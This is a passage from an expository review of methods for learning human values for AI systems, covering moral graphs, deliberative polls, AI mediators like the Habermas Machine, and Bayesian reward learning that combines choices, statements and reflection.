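Cards don't show what to do when values compete, so Klingefjord and colleagues also collected judgments about which of two values is wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another if, after learning to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. For example, Alice might once have chosen low-calorie lunches and now choose lunches that leave her feeling well. If the new criterion covers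 everything she cared about in the old one, she would probably call it wiser.

To collect these judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links.

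They ranked the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives a link more weight when it comes from a value that itself has support. Suppose people judge "feeling well" wiser than "few calories", and "looking after my body for life" wiser than "feeling well". A simple count would give the two wiser values one link each. With PageRank's usual settings, "feeling well" scores 1.85 times as much as "few calories", and "looking after my body for life" about 2.6 times as much.

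This method may give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is a single example, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations produced that value.

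A link records what participants think of an imaginary person's change of mind, which is weaker evidence than a change in their own. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read an argument for one direction. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop of values each judged wiser than the next. This consistency would be strong evidence of a shared view if people had proposed the links, but GPT-4 proposed them, so some of it may come from the model.

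Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. An easier check would be to write the reverse of each story and show it to different people. If a majority of each group approved of the change they read about, the link would mostly be evidence of how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

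### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three designers of the moral graph, treat the graph as one example of a "thick model of value". Such a model limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without settling which values people should hold. It might require that a value matter for its own sake, grow out of situations people have actually faced, hold up from several points of view, or improve on an earlier value.

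Besides preferences, they mainly criticize the use of plain text, such as a written instruction that an AI system should be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. A fuller record of why helpfulness matters, and how it relates to learning and integrity, would at least narrow the options.

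Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The restrictions on which criteria to include are also normative assumptions. For example, Edelman and colleagues would leave out acquiring wealth because they consider it merely a means to something else. Most people would agree, but an interviewer who applied this rule to a miser who sincerely valued wealth for its own sake would record the wrong values.

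They also point out that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They intend this as a criticism of plain text, but it also applies to values cards, because a chatbot drafts the cards.

### A reward model built from reflection

People can often judge an example before they can state a criterion. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that starts with examples and turns a conversation into a personal reward model. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by respectful behaviour. The examples were short recordings of a simulated agent picking apples on a grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. The system worked as follows:

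1. It sorted the recordings into groups of similar ones and showed the user a typical recording from each group.
2. The user said whether the agent had behaved respectfully, and why.
3. A language model guessed which features the user was relying on, and suggested others to consider.
4. The user responded. If their idea of respect had changed, they went back and judged the recordings again.
5. The system then asked about a new recording, choosing the one it was least sure how to classify.
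6. The whole conversation became the instructions for a language model that classified new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful.

In the fifth step, the system measured its uncertainty as

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

A recording with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1, so the system would ask about the first.

A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a driverless car has to harm one group or another. In both studies, the researchers compared the system with a baseline that collected examples and explanations but skipped the guided reflection. They also trained ordinary neural networks on up to 30 labelled cases per person, whereas the conversations used only four to six:

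| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Conversation without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

On respect, the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, which would score about 50%, because people meant such different things by the word. Participants used 12 features between them, and only one pair used the same set. They agreed more about the car, where pooling their labels worked well. Guided conversation therefore seems most useful when people differ and labelled cases are scarce, although the result for the car is very imprecise because it comes from only nine people.

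Another weakness of the comparison is that participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. In interviews, several of them described reconsidering their definition of respect because of the system's suggestions. If someone adopted a suggested feature, it would affect their labels and also appear in the reward model's instructions. The system would then predict their labels better partly because it had influenced them. Having people label some cases before the conversation would show how much of the improvement came from this influence.

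The transcript is still an unusually rich record because it contains verdicts, reasons and some changes of mind. Anyone who doubts a conclusion can look for where the user reached it.

### Discussion in groups

A deliberative poll records verdicts before and after a discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think with more time and information. In the procedure described in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the organisers first poll a random, representative sample about specific proposals. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then poll them again.

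In 2019, America in One Room brought together 523 Americans to deliberate on topics including tax and benefit reforms. Two later events under the same name covered climate and energy (962 people) and democratic reform (582 people). Hewitt and colleagues combined results from all three with those of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. They found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale after deliberation.

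The two polls show who changed their mind and by how much, but not why. Participants also can judge only the proposals the organisers wrote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) adds that the result describes a hypothetical public that has had the chance to think. The result can therefore be good evidence of considered judgments but a poor guide to how the actual public would vote next week.

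The results of deliberation depend heavily on who takes part. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought about 60 people in Colorado together in small groups. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and the others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the liberals had generally become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and members of the same group agreed with each other more than before.

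A group of liberals may become more liberal because its members can think of more arguments for liberal positions, so each hears new reasons to go further. They may also want the approval of those around them. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is correct. In either case, someone from Boulder might have reached a different considered judgment in a Colorado Springs group, so a learner needs to know who else took part.

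Mixed groups and balanced materials don't guarantee agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three large deliberative polls, found that disagreement grew after deliberation on 9% of the questions at Meta's 2023 forum. It also found that the support people heard or expressed for a proposal in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified it well. This fits the idea that reasons matter, but speakers who argue well may also be confident people whom others want to follow.

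### Texts that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a written statement for a group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its developers, explain how it works:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
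2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one or more drafts to show the group.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
6. The machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts. The members rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

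Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe are discussing their office canteen. Alice mainly wants healthy food, Ben low prices and Chloe good cakes. The machine drafts a statement for each of these aims, and a fourth that calls for "a decent choice at a fair price". If each person ranks the statement for their own aim first and the fourth statement second, the fourth wins by beating each of the others two votes to one, even though it is nobody's first choice and doesn't mention health or cakes.

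A statement that a group accepts is evidence of what its members can agree on, but it may not match the values of any of them. If a learner stored the canteen statement as Alice's view, it would lose the thing she cared about most. The procedure also collects each person's opinion, rankings and criticisms, which are much better evidence of individual values, so keeping only the final text would be a mistake.

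The machine did fairly well as a mediator. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the machine's statements were preferred to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues report that the groups became less divided, and that a demographically representative sample gave similar results. They also found that the statements represented majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave minority views too much weight after the criticisms. That might make a statement easier for everyone to accept, but it also makes it a less accurate summary of what the group thinks.

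Later critics have questioned the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that steering people towards consensus may conflict with their freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández objects that the training data, the target and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly accept this, noting that one could choose a different voting rule to amplify minority voices. Under such a rule, Alice's group could get a different statement even if none of its members changed their mind.

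Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no collective will for a procedure to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of one. They would use AI-written summaries to help people see where they agree and differ, but never to make binding decisions. This restriction seems sensible even if a collective will does exist, because every procedure described here could have produced a different text.

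### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Careful deliberation is scarce. Tessler and colleagues mention the public consultations used to rewrite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which were widely praised but took 20 years. Clicks and quick ratings, by contrast, are plentiful. If a learner could use what people say in the first few seconds to predict what they would conclude after an hour, it would need far less of their time.

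Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions asked for estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's claim was true, and people could look for evidence online. For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and another three minutes after that. For the political claims, they had up to eight minutes in total.

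The researchers then trained several algorithms to predict the slow answers. To imitate a shortage of slow answers, they repeated the training with about 97% of them hidden from the training data. A simple regression did best overall on the full data. Compared with always guessing 50%, it reduced the average squared error on the estimates by 29% with all the slow answers and by 17% when most were hidden. On the political claims, the reductions were only 10% and 7%.

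This shows that fast answers contain some information about slow ones, but the regression did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the person. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not predict answers to a new question or capture what was distinctive about Alice.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was unsuitable for further tests. The slow answers were too similar to the fast ones, real differences between people were hard to distinguish from chance, and there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind. The questions also had correct answers, and careful people tend to converge on those. Questions about values may not have correct answers, which could make people's considered judgments harder to predict. In a third task, which came closer to values, the researchers asked people how useful machine learning papers were for their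 own work, but too few volunteers took part.

Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford, says on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the web app used to collect the judgments has since closed. Ought had hoped the work would help with distillation, which means training a fast AI system to predict judgments that people reach slowly and with help.

More recent work uses language models to simulate deliberation. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 AI agents the profiles of imaginary Koreans and asked for their views on eight policy questions. The agents' answers differed from those in national surveys by 29 percentage points on average within each demographic group. When the surveys showed that one group supported a policy more than another did, the agents got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

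The researchers then had the agents debate in groups of six, and between 35 and 50% of them changed sides. The groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion when the agents couldn't see what the others had written, so most of the changes apparently didn't depend on the debate.

In a harder test, Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 survey, the first stage of a deliberative poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how they changed. The study used models released in 2026, so outdated models don't explain the failure. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments instead. This seems a better use, since a good argument is useful even if no real person has made it yet.

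*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits how many discussions anyone can join. Unless those people check the results, such a system records only predictions of their considered judgments. The Habermas Machine also predicts what people will think, but its users read the statement it writes and can reject it, so they have a chance to correct its mistakes.

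### When an AI system influences the judgment

The research on constructed preferences showed that no way of asking people about their preferences is completely neutral. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from such findings that asking is itself an intervention. An AI interviewer can intervene in more ways than a questionnaire, because it can choose each question in response to the last answer, suggest reasons and write the final summary.

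Hewitt and colleagues measured how much conversations with AI systems change people's views. They assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six language models, or to have a conversation about travel. They asked participants about the relevant policy proposals before and after. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said afterwards that their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about chatbots.

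The researchers compared these changes with results from the deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. On average, people's views moved in the same direction as in the polls, but the views of people who had talked about travel did not. Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. The polls had reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations didn't, and people's opinions became slightly more spread out. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system might also move people in the same direction for worse reasons.

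The six models affected opinions in very similar ways. Repeating an interview with a different model may therefore fail to reveal bias, since the models may all share it. A better comparison would include human interviewers or material written by people who disagree.

Varying the order of the arguments is a simple check. Suppose an assistant presents the case for toast first to a random half of a large group and the case for cake first to the other half. If 70% of the toast-first half choose toast but only 50% of the cake-first half do, at least 20% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The group's verdicts are then much weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the order makes no difference, the assistant may have chosen poor arguments for one side.

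Researchers can also vary the source of an argument. If a neighbour, an expert and an AI system have all made the same argument, researchers can present it to everyone but name only one of the three to each person, which keeps the attribution truthful. If the named source changes how many people are persuaded, some of them are responding to the source. That can be reasonable, as when people trust a doctor about allergies, but it would be worrying if people deferred to an AI system about what they should care about. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes the opposite problem, that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups don't take part, their judgments will be missing from the data.

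Tessler and colleagues recommend building principles of fairness into a mediator and using tools to monitor whether it follows them. Alice's assistant should also keep a better record by saving her original answer, marking which words in the final version are its own, and asking her again later without repeating its arguments. If she no longer recognises the reasons on her card a month later, they probably came from the assistant.

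## Combining the sources in one statistical model

Suppose Alice's assistant has receipts for three lunches of cake and a note of one remark in favour of toast. It can use both by multiplying likelihoods. If her choices and her remark are independent given her values, then

P(choices and remark | values) = P(choices | values) × P(remark | values)

Each term on the right has its own observation model, with its own reliability parameter β. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If the lunch she values has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, each choice or remark changes the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by the β of its source. Starting from even odds, with β = 1 for choices and β = 2 for remarks,

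log-odds that she values cake = 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1

which is a probability of 0.73. If β for choices is 0.5 instead, the log-odds are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. The assistant would order cake in one case and toast in the other, from the same receipts and the same remark.

The answer therefore depends on the assumed reliabilities and the amount of data. After thirty lunches of cake, the choices contribute 15 to the log-odds even at β = 0.5. One remark could outweigh them only if its β were above 15, which would mean that Alice misstates her values less than once in three million remarks. Receipts accumulate without any effort, so a learner that pools evidence this way will usually end up following behaviour. That would be reasonable if each lunch were independent evidence, but thirty lapses with the same cause, like the three lunches from one Sunday cake, provide much less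 evidence.

### One formula for every kind of evidence

To multiply likelihoods, the learner needs a likelihood for each kind of evidence. The recipe of Jeon and colleagues, which they call reward-rational choice, supplies one by applying the Boltzmann formula to a list of options and a map from each option to the outcomes that would follow from it:

P(option | reward) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the outcomes it maps to)

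The formula uses an average because one option can lead to several outcomes. For example, if Alice asks for "something light", any light dish would do.

Suppose the menu has salad, soup, quiche and cake. If Alice values health, salad and soup are each worth 2 to her and the others nothing. If she values treats, cake is worth 2 and the others nothing. With β = 1 throughout, three kinds of evidence work out as follows:

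| Evidence | Options | What each option maps to | Odds of health over treats multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: she orders salad from the menu | The four dishes | The dish itself | 4.6 |
| Comparison: offered salad or quiche, she takes salad | The two dishes | The dish itself | 1.8 |
| Utterance: she asks for "something light" | "Something light", "something filling", "anything" | An equal chance of each dish that fits the words | 3.6 |

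The comparison is weak evidence because someone who values treats would have no reason to prefer quiche to salad. If the assistant had offered salad or cake, the same answer would have multiplied the odds by 7.4, more than the free choice from the menu did.

The assistant knows the options in a comparison because it offered them, but when it interprets an utterance, it has to guess what else Alice might have said. If she didn't consider saying "something filling", her request multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of guessing wrong, which applies to any source whose options nobody recorded.

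The model applies to a surprisingly wide range of evidence. If people could cross a room by a paved path or over a carpet, and the carpet is spotless, a robot can infer that they have been avoiding it. Here the options are the room's possible states, and each maps to the past behaviour that would have produced it. Jeon and colleagues also point out that when people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is itself evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its path instead, so stopping it was presumably the better remedy. If Alice normally ignores her assistant's questions but one day writes it a long paragraph about lunch, the effort suggests that lunch matters to her.

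### Whether a considered judgment fits

Jeon and colleagues offer their recipe for use with future kinds of feedback, though they don't expect it to fit all of them. To apply it to a considered judgment, the assistant would list the conclusions Alice could have reached and match each one to the lunches it would order if it followed that conclusion. For example, "Toast on weekdays, but cake with my sister on Fridays" maps to a week of orders. The formula then assigns a higher probability to a conclusion the better its orders serve Alice's values.

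This works in theory, but the set of options is hard to determine. Alice can only reach conclusions that occur to her or that somebody suggests. If nobody mentioned an exception for Fridays, her choice of "toast every day" shows that she prefers it to cake every day, but it shows very little about what she wants on Fridays. The assistant would need a record of what she considered, which is another reason to keep the whole transcript and not just her conclusion.

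The formula also assumes that reflection tends to lead people towards what they value, which the evidence only partly supports. A learner can account for this uncertainty by using a lower β. In the study of retirement decisions, showing students their own inconsistencies reduced random error by about as much as multiplying β by 1.8 would. Multiplying the β for Alice's remark by 1.8 gives a β of 3.6 for her considered judgment in favour of toast. Replacing the remark with this judgment gives log-odds of 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, or a probability of 0.35 that she values cake.

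It would be tempting to keep the remark as well, which gives 3 − 2 − 3.6 = −2.6 and a probability of 0.07. But Alice began her reflection from that remark, so whatever was wrong with it may have carried over into her conclusion. The same is true of her receipts if the assistant showed them to her. The correct calculation is

P(receipts and judgment | values) = P(receipts | values) × P(judgment | values and receipts)

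The last term is the probability that she would reach this judgment after seeing those particular receipts. Estimating it would require an experiment in which some people see their receipts before they reflect and others don't. A learner that multiplies the separate likelihoods instead may count the same evidence twice. This is especially likely with considered judgments, because people form them by going over the other evidence.

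### Estimating the reliability of each source

Many researchers set β to 1, or to another fixed number, for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, estimated it separately for each kind, using people whose goal they already knew:

1. They gave the person a known reward function, such as points for squares of different colours on a grid.
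2. They collected a few demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop a robot, all aimed at scoring those points.
3. For each kind of feedback, they found the β that made the person's responses most probable.
4. They used these values to infer other reward functions that the learner did not know.

When two options are one point apart, someone who picks the better one 88% of the time has a β of about 2, while someone who picks it 62% of the time has a β of about 0.5.

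When simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, inferences were almost as good with fitted values of β as with the true ones. A default of β = 1 did much worse when the simulated people made many mistakes. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If Alice values toast but eats cake by mistake, the probability of that choice is 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5. A learner that assumes the higher β will almost rule out her true values after one mistake. If β is too low, the learner just takes longer to become sure of the right answer.

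Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when in doubt. This is good advice for a single source but less safe for several, because setting β too low for one source shifts the balance between them in the same way as setting it too high for the others. Lowering β for Alice's choices from 1 to 0.5 was enough to change her lunch.

A shared value of β also leads a learner to ask the wrong questions. Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that the learner should ask for demonstrations first, while it knows little, and for comparisons later, to refine the estimate. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best question depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations are more informative when the person is reliable, and comparisons when the person is unreliable. Someone who chooses almost at random from hundreds of possible routes will usually pick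 one that reveals little, but the learner can choose a comparison in which either answer is useful.

Real mistakes are partly systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, partly because the best β for them varied from one reward function to another. Even where fitting helped, a learner given the actual bias often did far better.

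Finally, they tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations but made no difference to those from comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose what to ask for. The sample is very small, but the pattern matches the prediction from the simulations.

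The method is hard to apply to values because it requires giving people a goal. Alice could try to pick the lunch with the fewest calories, and the assistant could count her errors. That count would measure how well she reads a menu, but not how often she gives in to cake when the goal is her own, which is what the assistant needs to know.

### How economists combine words and choices

A learner can find out something about the reliability of its sources without knowing the goal. From one source, it can estimate only the product of β and reward. But if two sources reflect the same rewards, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their βs. Economists who study travel have used this idea for decades. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, fitted a single model to what travellers did and what they said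 they would do, allowing for biases and random errors in the statements.

Suppose a researcher fits one model to Alice's choices of café and another to her answers to a survey about imaginary cafés:

| | Effect of each extra dollar | Effect of each extra minute's walk |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Survey answers | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Both sources imply that a minute's walk is as bad as paying 20 cents more. The survey numbers are simply twice as large, so her answers follow her tastes more closely than her choices do. A joint model would estimate one set of tastes from all the data, plus a scale of 2 for the survey. Economists describe the scale in terms of the influences on a decision that the model leaves out:

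β for statements / β for choices = √(variance of these influences on choices / variance of these influences on statements)

Choices often have more of these influences, such as rain or a friend's invitation, which a survey question can leave out.

If the survey had instead given −1.0 and −0.6, a minute's walk would be worth 60 cents according to her answers and 20 cents according to her choices, and no change of scale could make them match. Swait and Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. The researcher fits the two sources separately, then together with shared tastes and a free scale. If the joint model fits much worse, the sources differ in more than noise, and the researcher shouldn't pool them as if they measured the same tastes.

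Joint estimation is most useful when each source can fill a gap in the other. Past choices give no direct information about services that don't exist yet, while statements may be biased. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, used both to predict how many people would travel by train on each route if the service changed, and its model accurately reproduced the observed totals. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), added people's ratings of the service, treating them as signs of qualities that can't be measured directly. A model of values could treat remarks about health or friendship similarly.

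Economists also face the problem of Alice's thirty cakes. In *Combining RP and SP data*, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) criticise a popular shortcut for estimating the scale because it treats a person's repeated survey answers as independent of each other and of that person's real choices. They recommend a more flexible model that allows for these connections.

A larger difficulty in borrowing these methods is that a scale measures consistency, not honesty or good judgment. If Alice tells every survey that she wants toast, but only to look healthy, her answers will be consistent but biased. The researcher can add a term for this bias, but has to decide which source it applies to. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa looked for biases in the statements, which is sensible when the goal is to predict how people will travel. When the goal is to infer values, it amounts to a normative assumption that words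 can be systematically wrong while choices contain only noise.

Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, objects to treating choices as a gold standard. In many North American cities most available homes are detached houses, so living in one is poor evidence of preferring it. Hawkins thinks surveys can help but that neither source is sufficient on its own. Researchers can address part of this problem by including in the model only the homes a household could have chosen. They still can't infer from choices how much people would like a type of home that nobody has built.

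### Sources with different blind spots

Pooling can also settle questions that no amount of data from one source would settle. Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either does alone, because the combined data fail to distinguish two reward functions only if both sources fail to distinguish them.

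When Alice chooses between lunch at the café and a sandwich at her desk, the assistant can estimate how much she prefers the café from how often she goes. It can't tell from her visits whether she goes for the food or the walk. If she remarks that she goes for the food, the remark supplies the reason, but the assistant still needs the record of her visits to estimate how strong the preference is.

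Skalse and colleagues caution that, in a fixed environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities. For instance, asking Alice to compare whole lunch breaks doesn't help to separate the food from the walk, because potential shaping leaves the totals unchanged. Asking her to compare parts of a lunch break is more useful, because she could say whether she would take the walk with no meal at the end of it.

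Another remedy is to observe her in a different situation. If the café opened a branch in her building, someone who came for the food would keep buying it, while someone who came for the walk would probably go back to sandwiches. Collecting the same kind of data in a new situation may therefore be more useful than adding a second kind from the old one. A designer who wants to use several sources should first work out what each would leave uncertain, and add another only if it would resolve one of those uncertainties.

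The theorem assumes that the learner has the right observation model for every source. If it doesn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to combined data. Alice's words narrow the possibilities only because we already assume something about how people use words.

### Actions and instructions together

People often leave their words vague because their actions make the meaning clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, called CLIPS, that uses both. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each. It does so in these steps:

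1. It lists the goals the person might have.
2. For each goal, it works out a plan for the person and the assistant together, using the Boltzmann formula to allow for mistakes.
3. It calculates how probable the person's actions are under each plan.
4. It assumes that a request mentions a few important steps of the plan, and uses a language model to estimate how probable the person's exact words would be.
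5. It multiplies these probabilities to update its belief in each goal.
6. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given all the goals that remain possible.

The multiplication is safer here than it was for Alice's cakes because the model includes the plan behind both the words and the actions. The learner has to assume only that the words and actions are independent given the plan, so they can still be related through it. CLIPS also infers β along with the goals, starting from a range of possible values rather than fixing it in advance.

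The researchers also had to stop the assistant from treating its own actions as evidence. If it has stood still so far and assumes that this was part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person doesn't need help. Similarly, if Alice's assistant orders her lunch every day, the receipts partly record its own decisions, which it should not treat as evidence of what she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game about fetching gems from behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability it gave to the person's true goal:

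| Evidence used | Gem game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the game, actions alone were little better than guessing because there were only four gems, but they helped a lot once the assistant also had the words. In one problem, a person asks for a red key when there are three, and the direction they have been walking shows which one they need. Relying on words alone made the assistant's plans in the game 26% longer, and relying on actions alone made them 68% longer. A hundred people who saw the same problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their answers correlated closely with those of CLIPS, at 0.93.

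GPT-4V, a model from 2023, reached only 0.29. Newer models are much more capable, so this result isn't good evidence that an assistant needs such an explicit calculation today.

The researchers wrote the problems themselves, including the person's actions and requests, and designed many so that neither source was enough on its own. The results therefore show how much joint inference can help in such cases, but not how common they are. As in the robot game, the goals also involve no temptation or embarrassment, so they are much easier to identify than values.

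### Several kinds of feedback together

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each kind in ten environments, such as simulated walking robots and motorway driving, and no kind was best in all ten. They then averaged the six models' rewards, with and without giving more weight to the more confident models. In one environment the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but in another it did no better than a typical kind.

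Averaging models fitted separately to each source can let one with large numbers dominate, because each model has its own scale. The fitted models have also discarded the details that would show where each is reliable. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by inferring a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and decisions to stop a robot. It gives each kind of feedback its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods together. For ratings, it estimates how good an attempt has to be to earn each score, so a 4 needn't be twice as good as a 2. The researchers therefore don't have to choose how much weight each kind of feedback gets, although the noise parameters in the likelihoods still affect it.

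They measured how well a robot performed after training on the inferred reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the result of training on the true reward:

| Environment | Best single kind of feedback | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with few rewards | 95 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 |
| Swinging a jointed pendulum | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 100 | 100 |
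| Landing a spacecraft | 116 | 94 |

Combining the sources was clearly better on two of the grids, but clearly worse than demonstrations alone for the spacecraft. Its advantage was that nobody had to choose a single source without knowing in advance which would be best. On the grid with the cliff, averaging separate reward models scored only 55.

The combination also had more data, because it received the full amount of every kind of feedback. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the three control tasks. On the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better. They also gave the model false assumptions about the noise in one kind of feedback at a time. On the two grids they report in most detail, the combination kept half its performance or less when the false assumptions were about demonstrations, and at least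 90% when they were about any other kind.

Metz et al. and Baur et al. simulated all of their feedback from a reward function they had chosen. The simulated sources could be noisy in different ways, but they all reflected the same values. A real person's words and behaviour might reflect different values, as when a smoker says he wants to quit but keeps smoking.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, applied joint inference to language models. Developers usually train a model on example answers first, then fit a reward function to people's comparisons between answers, and finally train the model to earn that reward. Li and colleagues fitted one reward function to the examples and comparisons together, by maximising

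w × fit to the examples + fit to the comparisons

where w reflects how many examples there are relative to comparisons. For a simplified case with a fixed list of answers, they show that the joint method produces a weighted average of what each source would recommend alone, with more weight for the source that has more data. The usual method in effect adds two separately estimated rewards, so a poor estimate from a handful of comparisons can spoil a good one from thousands of examples.

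Models trained jointly scored higher than models trained in the usual way, both on standard benchmarks and according to a separate reward model. But combining different kinds of evidence may explain little of the improvement. In the experiments with smaller models, the 10,000 example answers were winning answers from the comparison dataset, so the two sources had much the same origin.

Weighting by quantity makes sense when each item is about equally informative, which isn't true of clicks, remarks and considered judgments. A platform might have a million clicks for every hour its users have spent reflecting on what they want from it, so weighting by quantity would let the clicks determine almost the entire result. To prevent that, the designer has to decide how many clicks an hour of reflection is worth, and can't base that decision on the number of clicks.

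## Combining sources that contradict each other

Deciding how much each source counts works when the sources differ only in how noisy they are. It doesn't work when an observation model is wrong about how the data arose. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks she most values toast, soup or cake, and starts with equal odds. She has said that she wants toast, and she has ordered cake for a week. The assistant's models give these probabilities:

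| Hypothesis | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 15.5% |
| Soup | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 69% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 15.5% |

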